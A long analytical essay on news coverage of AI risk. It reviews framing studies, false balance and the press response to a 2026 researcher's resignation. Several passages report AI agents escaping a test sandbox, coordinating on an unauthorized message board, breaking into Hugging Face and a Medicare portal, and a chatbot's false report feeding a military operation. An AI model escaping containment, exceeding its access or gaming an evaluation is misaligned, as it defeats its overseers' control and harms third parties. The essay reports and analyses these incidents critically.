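The same study found that news stories emphasize different dangers of AI in different countries. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6 percent of South African stories about AI's harms, 37.3 percent of American ones and 25.1 percent of Israeli ones. In the 27-country study, existential risk was most prominent in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9 percent, and least prominent in Africa. All of these articles were in English, which is a serious limitation in countries where most people read the news in another language.

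Piper and Pearman compared articles from North America with articles from China, India and the Middle East, all published between January 2022 and September 2024. They used GPT-4o and Google's Gemini to write a one-sentence moral for each story, then sorted the morals into types such as caution and innovation. North American stories about AI were about 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than stories from the other regions.

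Piper and Pearman also examined 4,000 articles that weren't mainly about AI. In North America, their statistical model put the chance that an article was negative at 33.1 percent for AI stories and 40.8 percent for the others. AI stories there were negative more often than in the other regions, where 13 to 15 percent were, but less often than other North American news. The regional difference may therefore not be evidence of American alarmism.

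Piper and Pearman then adjusted for how negative each article was, and the gap in cautionary morals fell from 15 points to 5. They took this as a sign that much of the caution came from the general negativity of North American news. The adjustment is less convincing than the direct comparison with other news. A story about a chatbot that harmed a child is negative because of what the chatbot did, so adjusting for negativity removes part of the difference they wanted to measure. Their "caution" category also includes stories about ethics and regulation, which are not necessarily alarming.

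*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a study in which Chinese state-aligned media emphasized national pride and almost never presented AI as a risk. North American newspapers could look gloomy beside such coverage without exaggerating anything, so it isn't a neutral standard for judging them.

### Led by industry, or alarmist?

In 2024 Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, summarized the research in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* and concluded that coverage tended to follow industry sources and often accepted their claims. The institute's 2018 study of British news had found that nearly 60 percent of articles about AI were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen also cited a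 review of 30 studies, most of which had found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a study of headlines, found that nearly two-thirds were neutral and that the strongly framed ones leaned towards opportunity.

Many people in the industry have the opposite impression. Nielsen reports that computer scientists complain in private about relentlessly negative coverage "obsessed with 'killer robots'". *Dream machine* (2026), a paper about AI and the creative industries, argues that journalists skip practical problems such as copyright and write about extinction instead because fear attracts readers.

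Both sides can point to real articles, partly because they are thinking of different periods. Most of the studies Nielsen summarized predate ChatGPT, and coverage was already changing. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2024) analysed 3,098 articles from the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo and found that coverage had become more critical over about a decade. Anthis and colleagues describe an earlier study of 30 years of New York Times articles, which found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for benefits such as better healthcare.

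They may also be counting different things. A study of all AI stories will include earnings reports and product launches, while a critic of alarmist coverage starts with alarmist stories. Counting negative stories is also a poor way to measure alarmism. *Criticism and Prophecy in media coverage of AI Controversies*, which used computers to analyse five years of press articles, found two distinct kinds of criticism: fearful predictions about autonomous robots, and complaints about bias, surveillance and censorship by the algorithms people use every day. A count of negative articles would combine the two, so a rise in reports of biased algorithms could look like a rise in fear of robots.

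News coverage can now be both led by industry and alarmist. In 2018, a technology executive in a news story was usually promoting something. But when Dario Amodei warned of catastrophe in September 2026, an article that quoted only him would have fit both descriptions. The earlier finding that industry sources make coverage more positive may not hold for such articles, and researchers should check whether it does.

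Researchers who interpret articles instead of counting them also disagree. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that the newspapers told a "technological drama" rather than a story of simple hype or simple fear. In this drama, governments, companies, experts and citizens struggled over a technology that was certain to arrive but had uncertain effects. The newspapers often compared AI with nuclear weapons. Magalhães thought that presenting AI as inevitable had served the big technology companies, because it left little room for people who wanted to resist the technology.

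Ranieri's *Media Coverage of Artificial Intelligence* was harsher about Folha. Ranieri analysed 104 articles from Folha and its rival O Globo and called the coverage superficial and uncritical, with little diversity of opinion. The two studies may have used different articles. They could also both be right, since a newspaper can report a struggle between powerful institutions while rarely questioning what any of them says about the technology.

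Critics also blame the way journalists describe AI. Davis (2026), in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, argued that describing machines as having human motives and emotions can exaggerate the threat they pose. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* measured how common this language was in 18,032 articles published by 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024. It was present but not dominant, and it varied more between outlets than between regions. It did not always make AI sound threatening. Writers also used it to repeat companies' hype, to explain a system quickly or to criticize its makers.

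### The missing measurement of autumn 2026

The article counts given so far all come from samples that end by 2024, so they leave out Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the break-in by OpenAI's agents and the chief executives' calls for a slowdown. They also cannot show whether the press became alarmist in September 2026.

The few newer samples have a narrower purpose or reveal less about tone. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) hand-coded 498 articles about AI in Danish companies. It recommended that journalists test AI's promises in practice, quote more types of sources and give more space to AI's limitations. That advice is consistent with a press that is too trusting, but it concerns only business coverage.

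*OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), a report by the media-analysis company Carma, examined 12,000 articles from 2025. It reported that OpenAI received 22 percent of the coverage of AI companies, while Anthropic, the company best known for warning about AI, received 4 percent. Carma's next report, *Perceptions of AI* (2026), examined 6,006 articles from 45 markets, but its sample ends in June 2026, just before the events that would have been most useful to study.

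The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated count that reaches the present. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* scans the news for harms that AI has caused or could plausibly cause. By 1 December 2026 it listed about 19,500, roughly 600 more than three weeks earlier. The OECD states that such events have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to attract more attention. That statement is undated, so it may not apply to this autumn.

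The monitor also counts events instead of articles, so Coxon's resignation would be a single event even if a thousand newspapers covered it. The software makes mistakes that a careful human coder would probably catch. On 1 December it classed a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit as an AI hazard, partly because of space debris. It also recorded real harm from a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network. The same entry mentioned cyberattacks on the Canadian government, which apparently had their own entry.

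A better study would take every AI story from the same outlets for several months before and after Coxon resigned. Its coders would record whether each article mentioned extinction, whether it endorsed, disputed or merely reported the warning, and whether it kept the speaker's conditions and time limits. They would count a newspaper as exaggerating if it dropped those qualifications, but not if it printed the full claim next to a good objection.

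## Balance and false balance, tested on the coverage of September 2026

A newspaper can print an extinction warning with all its conditions and time limits and still mislead readers by giving it too much or too little space. Reporters usually try to avoid this by being balanced, but "balance" can mean several things, and an article that is balanced in one sense may be badly unbalanced in another.

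### What balance can mean

The simplest version of balance is equal time, which gives two sides the same amount of space. It suits elections between two candidates and many disputes about values. It also protects reporters, who can apply it without understanding the subject.

Weight-of-evidence reporting gives each position space and credence in proportion to its support. Sharon Dunwoody, a scholar of science journalism who argued for this method, wanted reporters to find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lay and tell their readers. She didn't expect them to work out who was right. A reporter who gives equal time to positions with unequal support creates false balance, which makes the weaker position look as strong as its rival.

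Weight-of-evidence reporting can mislead readers when the experts are wrong. In March 2020 the World Health Organization stated as fact that Covid-19 was not airborne. Reporters who followed the official view and gave little space to scientists who disagreed misinformed their readers.

Neutral language is a separate matter. An article can give each camp ten paragraphs and still call one of them "doomers" throughout.

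The truth also need not lie midway between two opposing views. If one television guest is certain that AI will kill everyone and the other is certain that it won't, a viewer who splits the difference will settle on 50 percent. If the producer replaces the first guest with someone who says 20 percent, the same viewer will settle on 10, so the estimate depends on whom the producer books.

### The climate precedent

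The standard example of false balance comes from Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004). They sampled 636 articles about global warming that the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times and the Wall Street Journal published between 1988 and 2002. The table shows how the coverage treated the question of whether people were contributing to it.

| Treatment of the human contribution | Share of coverage |
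|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to the human contribution and to purely natural causes | 52.7% |
| Both views, with more emphasis on the human contribution | 35.3% |
| Emphasis on doubts about the human contribution | 6.2% |
| Only the human contribution | 5.9% |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had concluded in 1995 that the evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate, and most climate scientists agreed, but someone who read these newspapers would have thought scientists were evenly split. Few of the articles sided with the doubters, and most of the distortion came from articles that looked fair. In a follow-up study, Maxwell Boykoff found that by 2005 and 2006 American newspapers no longer diverged significantly from the scientific consensus.

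Both sides of the AI debate can use this precedent. A safety advocate can complain that pairing Geoffrey Hinton with a sceptic makes a widely shared worry look like one man's opinion. A sceptic can reply that AI causing extinction is a fringe idea and doesn't deserve half the article.

But the precedent fits forecasts about AI poorly. The Boykoffs studied coverage of global warming, which had already begun and which scientists could measure with thermometer records and ice cores, while nobody can measure what a superintelligence would do. AI researchers also disagree far more widely than climate scientists did, as Katja Grace's surveys show, so there is no consensus for a newspaper to misrepresent.

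Experts' financial interests are also harder to allow for than in the climate dispute, where fossil fuel companies paid for doubt and reporters therefore knew which claims to discount. Dario Amodei, who warned of an AI catastrophe, and Jensen Huang, who put its probability at zero, both had fortunes at stake. A reporter who refused to quote anyone with a financial stake would exclude most of the people who have worked with unreleased models.

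But some questions about AI are as settled as whether the planet is warming. Nobody involved disputes that OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, and an article would create false balance by giving equal time to someone who doubted it. Reporters therefore need to weigh the evidence for each claim separately, even within one article.

### Choosing sources for one article

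A hypothetical reporter is writing about the claim by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger that AI has a greater than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade. The reporter has a good survey of experts on that exact question and room for ten paragraphs of expert opinion. The survey figures below are invented.

| Expert's estimate | Share of experts | Paragraphs under equal time | Paragraphs under proportional weight |
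|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 20% | 5 | 2 |
| 1 to 10% | 40% | 0 | 4 |
| 10 to 50% | 30% | 0 | 3 |
| Above 50% | 10% | 5 | 1 |

A reporter who sees the debate as two camps will look for one person from each and end up with the two extremes. The most pessimistic experts then get five times their proportional space, the most dismissive get two and a half times theirs, and the 70 percent in between get none. If the pessimist puts the risk at 80 percent and the sceptic puts it at zero, a reader who splits the difference will arrive at 40 percent, although most of these experts put it at 10 percent or less.

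Giving views proportional weight requires more than counting the experts who hold them. Five researchers from one laboratory who have read the same internal documents provide less independent evidence than five who haven't met. An estimate based on published tests deserves more space than one based on a feeling. AI researchers may also know little about how the disaster they describe would happen, so a story about engineered pathogens should quote a biologist.

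### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began a set of experiments called ExploitGym, which launched tens of thousands of AI agents, according to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. The agents were supposed to stay inside an offline "sandbox". Perrigo (2026) reported in Time, in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, that they escaped onto the internet and used a previously unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's employees had not told them to do this, and for several days nobody at the company noticed.

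Two METR staff members and a Redwood contractor then spent six days investigating at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), and the company gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

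OpenAI first treated the break-in as a security problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it said it now understood that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". It attributed most of the activity to a research model it used only internally, and called the intrusion the most severe of its kind it had found.

This is good evidence that a leading AI company can lose control of its agents for days. It is also evidence that agents can cooperate to do something their makers never wanted. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because the agents were trying to do well on a test and showed no sign of wanting to hurt anyone. Safety advocates would answer that the paperclip story has always been a warning about harmless-sounding goals.

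Most outlets at first wrongly described a single agent acting over one weekend, according to breached.company (2026), a site that covers security breaches and admitted making the same mistake. By 26 August, four accounts that agreed about the forensics had corrected the story. They came from OpenAI, Hugging Face, the METR and Redwood team, and JFrog, a company whose software the agents had passed through. The early reports had understated both the number of agents and the length of the attack, whereas a press eager to exaggerate would be expected to overstate them.

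### The resignation and the weeks after it

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, 13 days after METR published its findings. He said he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to an Associated Press story that Fortune ran as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety. He predicted that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power, and warned that some people in the field thought AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

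Stanciuc (2026) described the argument more fully in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon was 27 and had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

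Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, gave his own estimate of over 10 percent, and added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

The AP reported that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can account for several. Weeks of coverage followed. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research which suggested that AI had gained more public prominence in one week than in the previous year. Prominence doesn't imply agreement, and a poll like this can't separate the effect of news coverage from that of Coxon's posts or the chief executives' statements. The backlash came just as fast. President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax on 14 September, and accounts with ties to the industry and the White House attacked safety advocates online.

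The AP story quoted or cited Coxon, Senator Bernie Sanders, the UN's human rights chief and two Anthropic employees who agreed with Coxon, but gave unnamed sceptics only part of a sentence. Anthropic and OpenAI had not immediately replied. This imbalance was fine for the claim that models had escaped from their test environments, because both companies had announced it themselves. The claim about human life needed more context. The story said "some" people who work on AI believe it but did not indicate how many, and no expert explained why they might be wrong.

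Stanciuc was careful with Coxon's words but less careful with Hubinger's. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to a plan for superintelligence, which she restated as "not on a path to finding one". Dropping "clearly" turned his doubt about whether Anthropic would succeed into a statement that it was failing.

### Was the press credulous?

Karl Bode, a technology journalist, thought the industry and the press had together made up the whole episode. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) accused reporters of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. He said that Coxon and others had given "zero evidence" for this and that Coxon had been at Anthropic for "all of four months".

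The last point is misleading even if it is accurate. Coxon may have spent four months at Anthropic and most of the three years he mentioned at OpenAI. Bode left out OpenAI, which makes an experienced researcher look like a newcomer. Fortune's headline made the opposite mistake by referring to "3 years of working at the lab", as if he had spent all of them at Anthropic.

Bode also attacked a claim about AI awareness, but the posts by Coxon and Hubinger that the AP and Stanciuc quoted don't mention awareness. They are about what AI systems will be able to do and whether anyone can control them. The argument that AI could cause human extinction doesn't depend on the systems being aware.

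His complaint about evidence is partly right. Coxon's resignation shows that he was worried enough to give up his job, but we learn little from it about how AI would kill everyone, and reporters should have pressed him on that. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull The Plug, made the same complaint about Hubinger's figure, writing that journalists "parrot the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence". But Jones also listed loss of control among the industry's old fears and wrote that "none of that has come to pass", although some of it had happened in July and several organizations had documented it.

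Bode makes a stronger case when he objects to calling Coxon a whistleblower. A whistleblower normally reveals hidden wrongdoing, but the accusations that made the news were mostly a judgment about a race that everyone could see. "A researcher who resigned in protest" would have been more neutral. The French media critic Thibault Prévost also put "whistleblower" in quotation marks. In *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, Prévost (2026) called the coverage a journalistic failure and mocked talk of hacking by a "civilisation" of machines. That word overstates what the agents did, which was to share notes about how to pass a test.

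Bode also used Coxon's politics against him. Coxon had praised Trump's dealmaking on Fox News and agreed with him that people had overplayed "global warming doomsday scenarios". The climate remark is some reason to doubt Coxon's judgment of scientific evidence. Bode wanted reporters to ask whom Coxon had voted for, but the answer would not help establish whether AI companies are cutting corners.

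Bode's most sweeping claim was that "nothing changed". Congress has not passed the regulation he wanted, but six days after he wrote, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the summer's incidents. The hearing was titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", but METR's president, Chris Painter, used more restrained language. He told the senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

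### Was the talk irresponsible?

In *Some of All Fears*, Andrew Sharp (2026), a technology writer who describes himself as a relative outsider, called anxiety about AI rational but the previous ten days of conversation "absurd and irresponsible". He blamed AI leaders for amplifying every alarming piece of evidence without qualification, and thought it was understandable that ordinary people, who were too busy to follow the subject closely, were frightened.

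Sharp's best arguments are about particular disasters. He pointed out that biological weapons are very hard to make, that launching nuclear weapons takes several people, and that large banks keep backups disconnected from any network. Coverage of an extinction warning should include such facts, because readers can check them and they make some routes to catastrophe less likely, though they don't rule those routes out. A system that can't launch a missile might still deceive the people who can, and American military planes had already taken off that spring to support an operation based partly on a chatbot's false report.

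He was too quick to dismiss the break-in. He was fair to call its consequences "exceptionally limited", but he also called the reporting by safety organizations arguably "way too dramatic". METR's finding that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored is hardly dramatic. One of the investigators used stronger language in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the incident "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". But OpenAI also called it a "warning shot", according to Muncaster's article *OpenAI* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026), even though the company had every reason to play the incident down.

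An incident can also be important even if it does limited damage. Investigators want to know why two airliners missed each other by 50 metres, even though nobody was hurt. Sharp added that the agents' behaviour was not emergent, meaning it hadn't appeared spontaneously, but even if he is right, OpenAI hadn't wanted it.

Sharp then turned to Amodei's record of warnings, which he considered vague and unfalsifiable. They vary a good deal:

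- In 2019 Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI thought the language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. They were mainly afraid that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. OpenAI released the full model later that year and little harm followed, so this one counts against him.
- In 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20 percent. He allowed one to five years, so it is too early to score.
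- In September 2026 he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Researchers can test for such a capability, and the period ends in September 2027.

One miss and two open warnings are a reason for caution about the next one, but they are not unfalsifiable.

A host of the podcast *Pod Save America* had said he took the warnings of AI's leading researchers very seriously because they were building the technology. Sharp thought this was exactly backwards and wanted the public to treat the researchers as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong". The science writer Philip Ball agreed, arguing in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators.

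Neither rule works for every claim. Coxon and Hubinger are good witnesses to how much time their companies give to safety and whether a plan exists. They have much less of an advantage in predicting what governments, armies and billions of people will do over the next ten years. Newspapers should not have treated these two kinds of statement alike.

### What readers still didn't know

Hugh Linehan of the Irish Times had a different complaint. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, argued that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". Some of those answers don't exist, since nobody knows the probability that AI will cause human extinction. But reporters could have told readers which parts of the story were established, which were opinion, and how widely experts held that opinion. It doesn't take long:

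> Jacob Coxon, who says he spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, has resigned, accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on another company, and OpenAI took days to notice. The attack shows that a leading company can lose control of its AI, but not that AI will kill everyone. Researchers disagree about how likely that is. In a 2024 survey, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, but answers to such surveys change with the wording of the question.

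An article that began this way would still leave Linehan's question open, but readers would no longer have to choose between Coxon and his critics. They could believe Coxon about the race but doubt him about the end of the decade.

Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, proposed leaving extinction out of the discussion. In the site's *Monitoring the AI Apocalypse*, published three days after the resignation, he called it "a big distraction" from the many lesser dangers that deserve concern. He thought it was almost beside the point whether the extinction scenarios were possible, true or silly. He compared the situation to handing the Manhattan Project to private companies, offering a trillion dollars to whichever built a bomb first, and forbidding the government to look.

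Marshall is right that the case for inspecting AI companies doesn't depend on extinction, but the case for a long and costly pause might.

### Who is doing the warning

Émile Torres, who helped coin the term TESCREAL, wants reporters to explain where the warnings come from. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) complained in November that newspapers kept quoting people from the movement, including Nick Bostrom, Daniel Kokotajlo and Coxon, without understanding its worldview. Torres, who belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019, listed seven questions that journalists should be able to answer from memory. The first two are what TESCREAL means and what its members mean by an existential risk.

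The second question is a good one, because "existential risk" also covers a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Torres says that for Bostrom's circle, those prospects include new "posthuman" species that spread through space. A reporter who equates existential risk with extinction may miss that some people who warn about extinction would welcome a future in which machines or altered humans replace us.

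Torres goes further, saying that if AI companies align a superintelligence with this worldview, our species will "almost certainly die out". That is a more confident prediction of extinction than Hubinger's, and it needs at least as much evidence. Torres cites Elon Musk's description of humanity as a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence and Amodei's expectation that people will be able to upload their minds to computers. Neither statement shows that Musk or Amodei would force everyone else to take part, or that the machines would obey if they tried.

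Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote a book on hostile coverage of technology companies, made a related complaint about the earlier wave of warnings that followed ChatGPT. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* sets out her case that newspapers frightened readers while ignoring the rationalist and effective altruist movements behind the warnings, and those movements' donors. She noted that frightening stories sell. A Guardian writer reported that an article on AI's worst cases drew five times as many readers as one on its best cases.

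Her main statistic, from an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, is weaker than it looks. Only 13 percent of the headlines concerned positive uses of AI, but the other 87 percent were not all alarming, since a headline about a merger or a court case is neutral.

Weiss-Blatt recommends that newsrooms explain who is issuing a warning and who pays for their work, stop presenting the future as either utopia or apocalypse, avoid describing AI as if it had human motives, and give more space to "balanced voices that provide evidence for their claims". The first recommendation is sensible if reporters also apply it to people who say that AI is safe. The second would please critics on the left too. Lennard, for example, objected to a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption because it left out data centres and military AI.

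She doesn't always follow her own advice. Her article says AI optimists "build" while doomsayers try to stop them "by any means necessary", which is as crude a division as the one she wants newsrooms to abandon. Her fourth recommendation also risks assuming that the truth lies midway. Reporters should quote people for their evidence rather than for being "balanced", because a moderate opinion can be as poorly supported as an extreme one.

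Such background matters less when readers can check a claim for themselves. They can find out whether agents broke into Hugging Face without knowing METR's view of longtermism, because Hugging Face published its own account.

### In defence of the coverage

Reporters could hardly have ignored what Hubinger wrote. Stanciuc stressed that the person responsible for the work was describing its state, and that the statement was neither a leak nor a clip taken out of context. If the chief engineer of a bridge put the chance of collapse at over 10 percent, newspapers would report it even if they doubted the number. The AP also reported the suspicion that such warnings are a way to make products seem powerful, and Coxon's denial that his was a "marketing stunt".

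Some of the coverage provided the background that critics wanted. *On the Media*, a public radio programme that examines the press, devoted an episode, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026), to what it called a "feverish debate". A newspaper feature excerpted in SEJ's *AI Could Possibly End Humanity. How Are Humans Supposed to Process That?* (2026) listed frightening possibilities, from a drone war to machines that hoard the world's resources, but attributed the fear to "some" people and noted that AI is far from the only existential risk.

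Other writers think the press had erred in the opposite direction for years. *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, an essay published before the resignation, praised some reporting in the New York Times and on NPR but complained that a "depressingly large share" of such outlets' AI coverage failed to take the technology seriously. One example was a writer who criticized ChatGPT at length and admitted never having used it. If readers had been hearing that AI barely worked, September's coverage may have corrected a false impression. But a month of exaggerated danger would not make up for years of dismissal, because readers who believed both would have been misled each time.

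The timing of the coverage is harder to defend than the coverage itself. METR's report on the break-in came out on 26 August, backed by transcripts, numbers and an independent team. According to Johnston, the weeks of serious coverage began with Coxon's posts. His resignation made a better story than a forensic report, but it added much less to public knowledge of whether AI companies control their own systems.

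## How commentary outlets place themselves between the camps

Reporters covering Jacob Coxon's resignation had to decide how much space to give his warning. Columnists, magazine editors and newsletter writers also had to decide where they stood, and many didn't want to side with either the safety advocates or the accelerationists. Some wrote guides to the factions. Others published essays on the dispute, rejected the labels, or admitted that they didn't know whom to believe. A few openly took a side and argued against the other.

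### Guides to the factions

AFP's guide on eNCA, published a week after the resignation, names 13 people and raises doubts about every group's motives. AFP reports that critics call Dario Amodei a hypocrite for selling what he warns about. It notes that accelerationists make their fortunes from AI and describes the big technology companies as anxious not to end up on the wrong side of a political fight.

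AFP is less even-handed with arguments. It gives the accelerationists a real argument by citing Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator and thinks safety rules threaten small companies that can't afford to comply. The section on "doomers" opens by saying that people have feared technology throughout history. AFP reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently powerful AI to wipe out humanity, but not why. It also doesn't mention the break-in at Hugging Face, although METR had published its findings three weeks earlier. A newcomer could conclude that only the accelerationists have reasons for their views and that safety advocates are anxious by temperament.

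AFP's middle group, "Proceeding with caution", is the oddest. It contains OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Their caution is mostly political, since AFP writes that Google, Microsoft and Amazon have long talked about safety while keeping regulation to a minimum. The accelerationists also want minimal regulation, so the two groups differ more in manner than in aim. AFP counts OpenAI as cautious even though OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems only two months before. AFP also attributes the accelerationist side's campaign money to Marc Andreessen and his allies, without mentioning that senior figures at OpenAI had helped to launch the same super PAC.

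AFP's guide fills the middle with companies, which leaves no room there for people with middle opinions. It omits Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology. It also omits critics of AI's present harms, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, which helps explain why all 13 people in the guide are men.

Guides from 2023 covered more groups. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) described several, and pointed out that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed the letter calling for a pause. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, included people worried about chatbots and deepfakes, and others who cared mainly about revenue or national security. But its opening calls the people worried about present problems "genuinely alarmed", and says the far-future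 risks "sound like science fiction". The word "genuinely" suggests that the alarm of people worried about far-future risks is less genuine.

ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, a reprint of a Washington Post guide, has the most useful format. It promises to decode each faction's ideology and financial incentives, and its entry on AI safety begins with "The argument". It also explains that "AI safety" used to mean practical problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. It warns that the groups are fluid and that insiders disagree about definitions. Its language is less careful. It calls the factions "strange but influential subcultures" and one of them a "sect", a word likely to make readers less willing to consider that the group may have a point.

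AFP wrote in 2026 that the debate had "hardened into warring camps", but it left out critics who fitted neither camp and were publishing that same month in The Intercept, Jacobin and elsewhere. Its account might otherwise justify a simpler guide to the debate.

### Publishing both sides

A magazine can let opponents speak for themselves instead of summarizing their views. The dispute between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander looked ideal for this. When Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate in September 2026, podcasters and debating societies rushed to volunteer as hosts.

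In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published in the online magazine Quillette, Pinker (2026) declined to take part in a formal debate with an audience vote. He called such debates a spectator sport and argued that they reduce a complex issue to two sides, reward clever put-downs, and depend on who turns up. He had taken part in only one, in which Malcolm Gladwell opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Pinker's side won, but he didn't think anyone had learned much.

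He was right that organizers could decide a debate's vote through who attends. People at the Harvard event on AI risk were far more pessimistic than AI researchers in general. Alexander agreed that such debates are bad for finding the truth, and said he had wanted one for other reasons, including the pleasure of watching Pinker squirm.

Writing suited the dispute better because Alexander could quote Pinker's arguments in full, answer them in order, and look up what Pinker had said years before. In 2022, for instance, the AI critic Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add another. Alexander expected larger models to manage it and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 did. Pinker took seven weeks to reply with an essay that Quillette lists as a 52-minute read. Its first heading, "Really? Really?", is a phrase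 from Alexander's letter.

But Quillette published only Pinker's side of the exchange. Alexander replied in his own newsletter, Astral Codex Ten. Someone who read only the magazine would have seen an hour of Pinker's argument, a few of Alexander's tweets, and whatever Pinker chose to quote.

Two other Quillette pieces from those weeks took Pinker's side. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), the magazine's founder, Claire Lehmann, interviewed Kaplan, who rejects the warnings. The headline at least attributes the verdict to him, and the interview covers both what the summer's incidents showed and what they didn't. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) discussed an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal. According to its summary, the real danger is "a mundane one" that the laboratories' "fixation on a coming machine god" has made worse.

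Korman's contrast is too sharp, because the same breach can be evidence for concerns about both poor security and loss of control. Poor security is mundane, and better security would have helped. But OpenAI counted the breach among cases of its own agents misbehaving, which is what people who worry about loss of control have in mind.

None of these writers thinks AI is harmless. According to the subtitle of Pinker's letter, AI's dangers are real, and Lehmann asked Kaplan where the real risks lie. Together they make a coherent case for ordinary safety work and against fear of extinction. A magazine can legitimately take this position on the dispute, but publishing several people who share it isn't the same as hosting a debate.

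Jacobin did better on this count when it printed Leigh Phillips's attack on the left's dismissal of AI risk alongside two articles by writers he might have been attacking. Kapoor and his opponents went further in 2025 by writing a joint essay on what they agreed about. A joint essay is less exciting than a debate, but each side has to approve the description of its own view, so neither can win by misrepresenting the other.

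### Refusing the labels

Matthew Yglesias, who writes the politics newsletter Slow Boring, objected to the two camps themselves. Nobody uses the term "electricity doomers" for people who want to regulate power companies, wrote Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An unregulated electricity market would cause unacceptable pollution and death.
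2. People who say so, and want rules, don't think electricity will doom us.
3. Most people who raise safety concerns about AI make the same kind of claim. They think it could do great good, and great harm if we are careless.
4. So "doomer" is the wrong word for them.

This argument about the word works well for Yoshua Bengio, whose 20 percent estimate leaves an 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and who wants rules because he thinks they could help. It works less well for Yudkowsky, who thinks we are probably doomed if companies carry on as they are. Yglesias allowed for exceptions, which he called "a handful of internet personalities". By the autumn of 2026, the exceptions included people who had worked at the leading laboratories, such as Daniel Kokotajlo.

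The comparison doesn't show that AI needs regulating. People know what a badly run power plant does because many have lived near one, but the camps disagree about whether AI could do something far worse. Yglesias also wrote that powerful technologies can doom us "if, and only if" we go ahead in a totally heedless way. The "only if" implies that a moderately careful company can't cause a catastrophe, which many safety advocates deny and which METR's review of Anthropic gives no reason to assume.

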